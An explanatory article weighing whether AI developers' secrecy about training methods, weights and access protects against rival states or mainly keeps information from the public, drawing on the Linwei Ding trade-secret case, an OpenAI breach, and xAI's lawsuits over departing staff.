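# Does secrecy about AI training keep capabilities from rival states, or only from the public?

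## What do AI developers withhold, from whom, and what is the dispute?

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Building one takes many specialised chips, huge amounts of text and other data, and a long series of engineering choices. Until the early 2020s, the leading laboratories described most of this in research papers. They have since largely stopped, and one reason they give is that competitors would use the information. People in Washington usually have China in mind; a Senate hearing in April 2026 was titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". Critics reply that a government with spies, money and engineers will learn the details anyway, and that secrecy keeps them from researchers, journalists and legislators at home.

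The dispute is harder to follow than it should be because "secrecy" can refer to three things that developers withhold and two very different ways of withholding them.

### Training details, weights and access

*Training details* are the facts about how a developer made a model: the computing power it spent (*compute*, usually counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP), the model's size and architecture, the data, and the sequence and settings of the training. Some of these facts are quantities and others are methods. Helen Toner calls the unpublished methods *algorithmic secrets* in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, includes model designs, training "recipes", bits of practical know-how and new research ideas. She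 told the senators that many of these secrets would fit in a few sentences, and that they often spread to other companies or countries when researchers who know them change jobs.

Quantities and methods are useful to different people. A compute figure lets a regulator judge how big a system a company has built, but it gives a rival's engineers at most a budget to aim for, because it doesn't show them how to spend the money. If those engineers learned a method that made each training step twice as effective, they could try it the same week, while most regulators would not know what to do with it.

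The *model weights* are the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Toner puts the file at several terabytes for today's leading systems. Anyone who copies it can run and modify the model without the team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it. A developer may release the weights but say little about how it trained the model, or describe the training and keep the weights. Models whose weights anyone can download are called "open-weight". *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta launched a new set of them in August 2026.

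People who worry about theft disagree over whether to protect model weights or the training recipe first. Toner calls the weights the companies' crown jewels. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China, and that the algorithmic secrets behind the next generation of models needed protection immediately. He expected weights to become decisive later, when a stolen model could do AI research.

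Developers can also withhold *access to the running model*, which lets a user send questions and get answers while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Because developers sell this access, they cannot keep it from strangers for long, and a rival who subscribes can train its own model on the answers, a practice known as *distillation*. But they can delay the launch. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, guessed that three to nine months typically passed between when a new capability first existed inside a company and when the public heard of it.

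One proposal treats the three differently. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for slowing AI development so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive only in 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, would make nearly all algorithms, code and experiments public, guard the weights against the strongest state attackers, and leave consumers free to use the models. It relies on limiting the data that leaves the research data centres to about one megabyte per second. At that rate a written-out algorithm could get out in an instant, but a terabyte of weights would take up the whole channel for more than eleven days. A public database would record everything that went out.

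### Leaving out and locking up

*Non-publication* means leaving training details out of published papers, and a company can do this while doing little else to protect them. It takes almost no effort, and it keeps the details from anyone who can learn about a model only by reading what the developer writes. *State-proof security* is protection meant to withstand the best-resourced intelligence services, and it would affect a laboratory's hiring, buildings and daily work. Most companies fall between the two, with the passwords, access rules and confidentiality agreements of any technology firm.

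Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI laboratories had stopped publishing their advances but were careless about protecting them. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, he said, with hardly any background checks or internal compartments, and talked about them at parties in San Francisco. He was advocating a security crackdown, partly from inside knowledge that readers cannot check, and the companies have had two years to improve. But a laboratory can withhold its research from the public and still protect it poorly against theft, which is the situation the critics have in mind.

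Developers can also disclose information to some audiences and not others. Toner distinguishes disclosure to the public, to the government and to a third-party auditor, who might inspect sensitive material in the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. A developer could therefore leave a training detail out of every paper and still share it with someone who has the power to object.

### How the papers went quiet

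OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a convenient marker of the change toward secrecy. OpenAI disclosed little more than that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the neural-network design most language models share, trained to predict the next word fragment in public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", the company withheld the model's size, the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method.

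It drew the line with some care. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict the performance of a very large model from much smaller ones, and it explained that it had done so by fitting the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to training runs up to 10,000 times smaller than GPT-4. Here L is the final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, C is the training compute, a and b are constants that the fit supplies, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The prediction came out accurate. But the accompanying graph counts compute in units of GPT-4's own, so that the finished model sits at 1 on the axis. A reader learns that the method works, and over what ratio, and cannot recover the amount.

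OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Its stated reasons did not mention China or any other state. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, put competition first when he spoke to Kahn (2023) for *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*. He said OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its achievement quickly, and that safety would become an important reason later, once models could easily do great harm. In STVP's *Open source vs closed source AI* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, the interviewee, apparently Sutskever again, gave the two reasons in the same order.

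The stated motive in 2023 was mainly commercial, but an argument about rival states developed alongside it. Hasnain's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* quotes a July 2024 letter in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to "some people" who wanted closed models in order to keep them from China. Secrecy could serve one of these purposes without serving the other. OpenAI's American competitors have no intelligence service, so non-publication might delay them for a good while even if it did nothing to stop China.

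In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the industry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that he favoured publishing more research and that his company was "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). Developers have since disclosed less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer give training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), though outsiders can still estimate compute. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 within a year.

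### The critics' argument, premise by premise

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about advanced AI would set off a race in which the least careful competitor won. He changed his mind because he came to believe that the rivals would race as hard as they could in any case, and that the Chinese government would find out what was going on whether or not the American public did. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress and failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. He is chiefly concerned with what the newest systems can do and why their makers think them safe; training recipes come second. To carry his argument over to training details takes five premises:

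1. Well-resourced rivals have routes to the details.
2. The routes deliver the details that matter.
3. They deliver them soon enough to be useful.
4. Outside observers lack these routes.
5. Observers would have used the details if developers had published them.

The argument's conclusion is that not publishing training details weakens oversight and protects little. The claim about oversight depends on premises about observers, and the claim about protection on premises about rivals, so either can fail alone. If Chinese laboratories learned nothing from leaks, secrecy would protect a good deal, though it might still leave the public badly informed. Secrecy would be harmless, even where it protected nothing, if observers had no use for details such as a dataset's size or a training schedule.

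A *well-resourced rival* here means a state, or a company that a state can support, with the money, staff and chips to train large models. Such a rival can steal documents, hire people who know the methods, distil a model it can query, or find the method through its own research. The last route, *independent rediscovery*, needs no leak, and Toner warned the senators against making policy as if Chinese advances rested on theft alone. A rival that had tried all four routes for years and learned nothing would refute the premise that such routes exist. Evidence of this is scarce because intelligence services announce neither their failures nor their successes. Critics also struggle to find evidence. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's view that China gets nightly downloads of all American AI research, but Andreessen presents this as an assumption.

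How much a rival gains from the details that reach it depends on how much of a laboratory's skill can be transferred. A new architecture can be described in an email, but a dataset that a company has spent a year cleaning is too large to send that way, and some know-how may be of little use to people who lack the chips to apply it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates that if nearly all research were public, about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would reach covert projects elsewhere. The estimate depends on how much progress comes from better designs, which anyone could read, and how much from improvements to large datasets, a good part of which would stay inside the company. The plan calls these numbers very rough and disclaims expertise in security. Even so, people who favour publication do not think it would hand over everything, and stolen material could well be less complete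 than a full public record. The case against secrecy would be weaker if a rival had the withheld documents and enough chips but still could not reproduce the result.

Timing also matters. The *lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its appearance at a rival. A secret that reaches a rival within weeks is worth nearly as much as a published paper, but it is worth little once the field has moved on. Aschenbrenner predicted that, with the leading laboratories no longer publishing, a few American companies would pull ahead by the equivalent of ten or a hundred times the compute, unless their secrets leaked. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Anthropic's top model led its Chinese competitors by only 2.7 per cent, and that American and Chinese models had traded the top ranking several times since early 2025.

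A gap of a few points on a ranking is evidence against the hope that secrecy alone would produce a long lead, although points cannot be converted into months. The gap does not prove a leak, since Chinese laboratories may have found the methods themselves. The evidence would count against the critics of secrecy if the lag had grown after American companies began disclosing less, by more than US limits on chip exports could explain.

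Outside observers are researchers, journalists, civil society groups and officials without privileged access to a developer. They do not hack or bribe, and few of them can outbid a laboratory for its staff. They can still learn from leaks, though. Aschenbrenner mentions articles and San Francisco rumours that purport to give extensive details of the companies' algorithms, and a reporter can pick up a rumour as easily as an agent can. But a rival with chips can test a rumoured method by training a model with it, which a reporter cannot do. The premise would fail if observers could reliably reconstruct the details from outside, or if auditors and officials already received them in confidence. Toner's testimony is evidence against the second possibility in the case of government officials. She described frontier development as taking place inside private industry, with little visibility for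 Congress or the executive branch.

The premise that observers would have put the details to use gets less attention than it deserves, and the best reason to doubt it comes from someone who wants more transparency. Toner lists what she thinks outsiders most need:

- the results of tests for capabilities and risks;
- the goals that companies train their models to pursue;
- the companies' reasons for thinking their precautions sufficient;
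- data on how far AI already automates AI research;
- reports from whistleblowers.

She points out that this overlaps little with architectures, recipes and datasets. If she is right, the public could have most of the oversight it wants while training details stayed private.

The AI Futures Project disagrees. It argues that outsiders who can inspect code and training runs can check a developer's safety case (the argument that a system is safe enough to build or release) and look for loyalties that a company has secretly trained into a model. Researchers could test this argument by looking at past models whose developers did publish such details and checking whether any outsider found a danger or false claim that only those details revealed. If nobody did, withholding them has done little harm.

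### Publish, or guard better

Zuckerberg, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner all think that spies can steal from AI laboratories, but they disagree about what to do. Zuckerberg concluded that the laboratories should give the weights away. In his 2024 letter, excerpted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, he wrote that America's adversaries are "great at espionage" and that closed models would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies. Meta was promoting openness as its own strategy at the time, and in August 2026 Zuckerberg was still complaining that American "restrictions" benefited "foreign labs". Kokotajlo wants the public to see capabilities and safety arguments but would keep the weights away from terrorists. Aschenbrenner, who considers the leaks at least as serious as the other two do, concludes that the country must lock the laboratories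 down.

All three can reason correctly from the same premise. Let H be the harm if a rival obtains a certain detail, V the value to society of making it public, and p the chance that the rival obtains it under present security. The companies' current silence therefore has an expected harm of pH. Publication causes harm H but adds value V, so it is better than silence whenever V is greater than (1 − p)H. The critics are right that this threshold falls as a laboratory's security gets worse.

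A developer could also stay silent and spend S on security that lowers the chance of a leak to q. The expected loss is then qH + S, so publishing is better only if V + S is greater than (1 − q)H, a condition that does not depend on the present leak rate, p. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.9 and q is 0.2. Publishing then gives up 0.1H relative to present practice, but 0.8H relative to a well-guarded laboratory. A high p also strengthens the case for security, which saves (p − q)H, here 0.7H, in return for spending S. The sketch leaves out timing and treats a detail as either wholly kept or wholly lost. Still, it shows that "the secrets leak" cannot settle the choice between publishing and guarding, which depends on how far security could reduce the leaks, what that would cost, and how much public knowledge is worth.

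Aschenbrenner is fairly hopeful that the secrets can be defended, though against a determined state only with the government's help. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls that level of security for algorithms incredibly difficult. Its rough estimate is nevertheless that only about 14 per cent of algorithmic progress would escape from sealed sites that researchers could not leave, compared with 67 per cent under full publication. The plan still recommends publication, because it treats bad regulation by ill-informed governments as a greater danger than covert projects. This judgement about V assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow down and inspect each other's data centres, so it does not carry over directly to a single company deciding what to publish next month. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges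 that companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China.

That lead may matter even to people with no stake in who wins. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* discusses a model of technological races in which a leader who is comfortably ahead can spend effort on safety and still stay ahead. Spying shrinks the lead, so someone who cares only about accidents has a reason to oppose it.

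Developers claim less for secrecy than the geopolitical debate suggests. Sutskever spoke of stopping rivals from copying GPT-4 *quickly*, and a few months' delay can be worth a lot to a company in a fast-moving market, even if a foreign intelligence service reads everything in the meantime. Developers have a reasonable commercial motive for secrecy whether or not it helps national security, so their silence is weak evidence for the security argument.

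Toner told the senators that commercially sensitive information inside AI companies is already vulnerable to espionage, so anyone weighing a disclosure rule should count only the harm that the rule adds. A post on a public website may add more than a confidential report that the government stores on a classified system, which may add very little. She opposes forcing companies to reveal information that would damage their competitiveness, and considers training recipes and full datasets among the more sensitive items. In earlier testimony to a House subcommittee, which CSET published in 2025, she said that protecting the companies' trade secrets and monitoring what they build were both national security interests and need not conflict. Whether they conflict depends largely on how much an overseer can learn about a model without knowing how its developer trained it.

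## What have documented thefts and break-ins taken?

Theft is easier to study than the other ways a rival might get AI secrets, because a prosecutor has to show in open court what the thief took and for whom. The case of Linwei Ding is unusually well documented. Ding, a Google software engineer, copied internal documents about the company's AI supercomputers while setting up a business in China. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Both sides are appealing.

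### What Linwei Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its data centres. According to government figures in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, to a personal account between spring 2022 and spring 2023. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of them were trade secrets. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, puts those at 2,425 pages, about a sixth of what he took. The phrase "more than 2,000 pages" in official statements refers to this smaller set. In the indictment, prosecutors sorted the alleged secrets into seven categories and charged one count of theft and one of espionage for each.

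The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published the day after the verdict, describes what the documents contained. They covered Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built on graphics processors, the more common kind of AI chip. They also covered a custom network card, the software the chips use to communicate, and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. That last item is important because a large model does not fit on a single chip, so engineers have to divide the work among thousands and coordinate them. According to The Wire China, dividing the work can cut a training run from years to possibly weeks.

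The department's list includes no language model's architecture, dataset, training schedule or weights. Ding took knowledge of how to build and run the computing systems that train models, rather than how to train a model. Papers about new models seldom described such systems in this depth even when laboratories published freely, so Google's decisions about what to publish had little to do with the loss. Google also guarded the material partly for commercial reasons. Reuters notes that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

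Google had not guarded the documents very closely. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and that the company labelled its confidential files incoherently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The lawyers had a reason to stress this, since American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The jury rejected the defence after about three hours. But Ding's copying showed that a company can meet that legal standard and still fail to stop a thief on its own staff.

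### A start-up or a state

Ding's first Chinese partner was Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up working on encryption and data security. The Wire China reconstructs their relationship from messages shown at the trial. The two men spoke by video in May 2022, the month Ding began copying files, and in June Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. After ChatGPT appeared, they planned to raise an initial $5–8 million, buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer able to train a large language model. Several prominent investors turned them down. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which had two full-time employees and one part-time. He also entered MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme run by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive.

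In the autumn of 2023, Ding wrote to Lu that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in the company if Lu took part. He also met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing and named the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon as a prospective customer. He applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government programme that recruits skilled people from abroad, and promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. The Justice Department argued that he meant to benefit two Chinese government-controlled entities by helping to develop a supercomputer and custom chips.

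The espionage charges failed because of when the thefts took place. Under US law, economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, while ordinary trade-secret theft does not. The thefts that prosecutors put to the jury ended in April 2023, several months before Ding's dealings with state bodies. At a hearing in the summer of 2026, which Courthouse News covered, Judge Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. The prosecutors answered that Ding could have conceived the plan as early as May 2022. They also pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was already seeking state customers. But they had never told the jury that this download was a separate theft, and Chhabria would not let them add it afterwards.

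Chhabria also wrote in his order that no evidence at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government or showed that Ding meant to give officials the secrets, according to the extract in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But in June, when he refused to overturn the theft convictions, the judge wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported.

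The acquittal concerns only what the government proved about Ding's state of mind during one twelve-month period. A machine built for a state-owned customer in 2024 would have served that customer whatever he had intended in 2022. But the acquittal does remove the best-known supposed example of AI espionage for Beijing. After the verdict, Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called the case the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. That conviction no longer stands, though an appeal court could restore it. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove this kind of intent through communications, payments or a documented relationship. The judge did not think they had done so here.

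On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports a $2,500 fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report, says the prosecution had asked for 70 months in prison.

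In October the State Department imposed sanctions, which do not require a jury verdict, on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but The Wire China says Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving MiraclePlus a 7 per cent stake in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry responded to the sanctions by saying that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, the Associated Press adds, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according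 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

It matters whether a thief works privately or for a state, because competing in AI takes chips, staff and money as well as documents. Ding's company of three or four people had hardly any of these resources, whereas an intelligence service could have passed the same pages to a national laboratory within days. Privately stolen documents may still reach a state programme through customers or investors, but that takes longer and can fail at several points. Ding had only got as far as signing up partners when the FBI came to his door.

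### How Google found out

Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files and asked him about it on a video call. He said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents he held. The investigator then closed the case. The Wire China reports that by then, more than 14,000 pages had been in Ding's personal account for months.

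Late that month, somebody outside the company told Google about a presentation in Beijing in which Ding had offered investors a copy of Google's computing platform adapted to Chinese conditions. Google suspended his network access within an hour. Its investigators then searched the logs from his work laptop and found the uploads. Google called in the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his house the next morning. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. On this account, Google's own monitoring had picked up only a small part of the copying, although The Next Web credits the company with detecting it.

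About nineteen months passed between the first copying and the tip. Google had a record of the uploads throughout, but its software logs about six million uploads and downloads a day, and a record is of little use until someone has a reason to look at it. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that the company's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". He said he had seen Ding's behaviour in other cases, "but not quite as blatantly".

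### What became of the documents

Nobody has shown that the theft produced any AI capability. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them. He did download them to his own computer about two weeks before he resigned, which looks like preparation to use them. His lawyer told the jury, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." The Straits Times reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models, but reports of the trial do not link any such product to the stolen documents. Prosecutors did allege that a demonstration video he sent to MiraclePlus showed Google's technology and not his own.

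The two sides also disagreed about how much the documents would have helped a competent engineer. The prosecution said they would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" and so undercut a decade of Google's work. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, studied the 105 documents and thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from them. The verdict does not settle the question, because prosecutors had to prove only that Ding had stolen secrets that had value, not that a copy would work.

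Some less partisan evidence comes from people deciding whether to fund or hire Ding. One investor turned down the Rongshu project in April 2023 because the pitch left out many technical points and needed more implementation detail. Ding already had hundreds of Google's documents in his account by then, so either he did not use them to fill the gaps or they could not fill them. A Chinese company that had interviewed him earlier worried that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because so much of its infrastructure was built in-house and tightly integrated. Documents describing a system built from Google's own chips, network cards and software are less useful to a reader who has only a limited number of Nvidia chips.

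Ding's sentence is also weak evidence on this question. The Next Web expected it to depend on how the federal guidelines treated the value of what he took and on whether he meant to use it commercially. The standard range came out at zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". A range that low suggests that the proven financial loss was small, but it doesn't show that the documents were worthless to a rival, since secrets that nobody has used or sold are hard to price.

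Yuan seems to have wanted Ding's knowledge at least as much as the files. In August 2022 he messaged Ding about Google's internal document library and suggested that Ding tell Rongshu's software group about it. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that it applied to the documents, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". Whether or not Ding was right about the law, a rival might get some of the benefit of a theft from what an employee knows, without receiving any documents.

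### Messages at OpenAI, data at Mercor

The best-known break-in at an AI laboratory did not lead to a trial. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer information. Aschenbrenner, then an employee, warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

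This incident bears more directly on training details than the Ding case does. Engineers who discuss a model in a chat explain what they tried and what went wrong, and an algorithmic secret may fit into a single message. But to recover a method from the conversations, a reader would have to work out which suggestions the team had adopted and which it had soon dropped. The newspaper did not connect the stolen details to any rival's model. The belief that the hacker acted alone came from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in its being true.

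In 2026 intruders breached Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write and grade material that AI laboratories use to train their models. Such suppliers hold information about training that the laboratories never publish. A competitor can learn from a laboratory's task orders and marking instructions which skills the laboratory is trying to teach and what it regards as a good answer, but not how much of the material went into training, in what order, or alongside what else. A laboratory that secures its own systems may still depend on the security of a contractor that works for several of its competitors.

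Many of the other recent criminal cases concern hardware. The Next Web reports that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was charged over exports to China. If the allegations are true, the people involved supplied compute, which secrecy about training methods does not protect.

### Thefts that nobody reports

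These cases are a poor sample of thefts because all of them became public. Ding was caught because he had to advertise to attract investors, which a thief paid by an intelligence service would have no reason to do. The OpenAI break-in stayed out of the news for more than a year because the company chose not to announce it. Reporters, not regulators, eventually revealed it. Other companies may have had break-ins that are still secret.

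This affects the kind of theft that people know about as well as the number. Suppose there were twenty thefts for private gain and twenty for a state, and that ten of the first group came to light but only one of the second. The public might conclude that states are a minor part of the problem when they are behind half of it. Nobody knows the real rates, but a state's thieves are probably harder to catch, so the shortage of proven state-directed cases is weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

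It is no evidence that they are common, either. If each theft has a chance r of becoming public, independently of the others, then the chance that k thefts all stay hidden is

(1 − r)^k

If r is 5 per cent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten thefts would all stay hidden. If r is 50 per cent, the chance is about one in a thousand. How much we can infer from public silence therefore depends almost entirely on r, which outsiders can only guess. People who say that China already has everything are in effect assuming that r is very low and k is high. A low detection rate makes their claim hard to refute but isn't evidence for it.

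The same difficulty applies to model weights. None of the incidents described here is known to have exposed the weights of a leading closed model. The Justice Department's list of what Ding took includes no weights, and the OpenAI intruder reportedly never reached the systems that would have held them. Mercor supplies material to laboratories, which does not require a copy of their models. Weights have leaked in other circumstances. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had given them to selected researchers. That leak became known because whoever was responsible wanted to share the file.

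A state that stole weights would want to keep the theft secret, and it could run the model on its own machines, where nobody outside would see it. If the state, or a company it supported, released a strong model of its own, observers would have trouble telling whether the strength came from stolen weights, distillation or good research. Because the file is so large, copying it might leave traces on the victim's systems that investigators could find. But the victim would have to look for them and then decide whether to tell anyone.

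The ease of the thefts supports the critics' argument more than the stolen material does. Nobody could have learned to train a leading model from the pages Ding took. But he was an ordinary engineer without training in espionage, and he copied documents for about a year without setting off an alarm that led to action. He did this at one of the world's most experienced technology companies, so a professional spy with the same access could presumably have done it too, and chosen the files more carefully. It is uncertain how far this applies to today's laboratories. Google's security in 2022 may be a poor guide to its security in 2026, and a company that lets a hundred thousand people read about its data centres may let only a few dozen see how its next model is trained.

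## How much know-how leaves with departing staff?

An engineer who changes jobs can take years of a laboratory's experience to a competitor without copying a file. Ding said this to his Chinese partner, and he was largely right about this, because much of what a laboratory learns is never written down.

Departing staff know which experiments failed. A paper on a new model describes the design that worked and may leave out the twenty its engineers tried first. Someone who saw those failures can save a new employer the chips and months it would take to repeat them. Former staff also know which settings hold up at scale. A method that works on a small model may cause a "loss spike" on a large one, a sudden jump in the model's errors that can force engineers to restart from an earlier saved copy. People who have dealt with a few of these learn the warning signs. They also know how their old employer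 divided its chips among projects, and so can give a competitor a good idea of which research was working.

Most of this know-how could be written in a memo, and a departing researcher could explain much of it in a short conversation. *Tacit knowledge*, in the strict sense, is skill that its owner cannot fully put into words, such as a feel for when a training run is about to go wrong. A rival can get unwritten facts from a job interview or a paid consultation, but it usually has to employ the person to get tacit skill.

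### The laser that nobody could build from papers

In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge by following physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser first built at a Canadian defence laboratory. The design had been published in journals, but Collins found no one who had got the laser working from published sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had dealt personally with someone from a laboratory that already had a working one, and some who had such contact still failed.

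Secrecy was part of the trouble, since some of the physicists answered their competitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the experienced builders also left out details they did not know mattered. For instance, the laser worked only if certain wires were short, and a circuit diagram does not show wire length. Builders who had happened to arrange the parts compactly had no reason to mention the length.

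If AI training resembles laser-building, a rival would learn less from a published recipe than developers fear, and more from hiring one good engineer. But training a model probably depends less on tacit knowledge than building a laser did, because much of an AI recipe is code, which specifies its settings exactly and runs the same way on similar machines. A team can also test a half-understood method on a small model within days. The tacit knowledge that remains probably mostly concerns running very large jobs, which few people have done.

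### What the law lets people take with them

Most leading American AI laboratories are in California, where contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor are generally void, though they can be enforced in many other places. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain on its payroll for up to a year so that they could not start work elsewhere. After a year, some of what they knew would have been out of date.

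Californian employers can still sue over trade secrets, but the law protects their files better than it protects what departing staff remember. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary, explains that many American jurisdictions recognise "inevitable disclosure", the idea that someone who takes a similar job at a competitor is bound to use the old employer's secrets there. California's courts reject it because it would in effect impose a non-compete clause. Merely possessing a secret does not break the state's law either, so the old employer has to show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it.

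Two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have tested these rules. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account, had sold about $7 million of company shares three days before he quit, and had later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room. In September Judge Rita Lin barred him from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI withdrew its offer. The suit and the FBI's investigation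 were both still running in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*, and the allegations remain unproved.

The order against Li shows that the law treats files and memory differently. The order would lapse once the files were gone, even though Li would remember as much about training Grok as before.

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to eight people who left at around the same time and to no misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI's amended complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The company claimed that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and in other late stages of training that Li understood, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade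 Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

A competitor would want that sort of know-how from a new hire. But Lin dismissed the amended complaint on 15 June, this time without leave to amend. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a contrary ruling might expose any employer who did so to liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit harassment. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI has appealed, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants about $1 million in legal fees.

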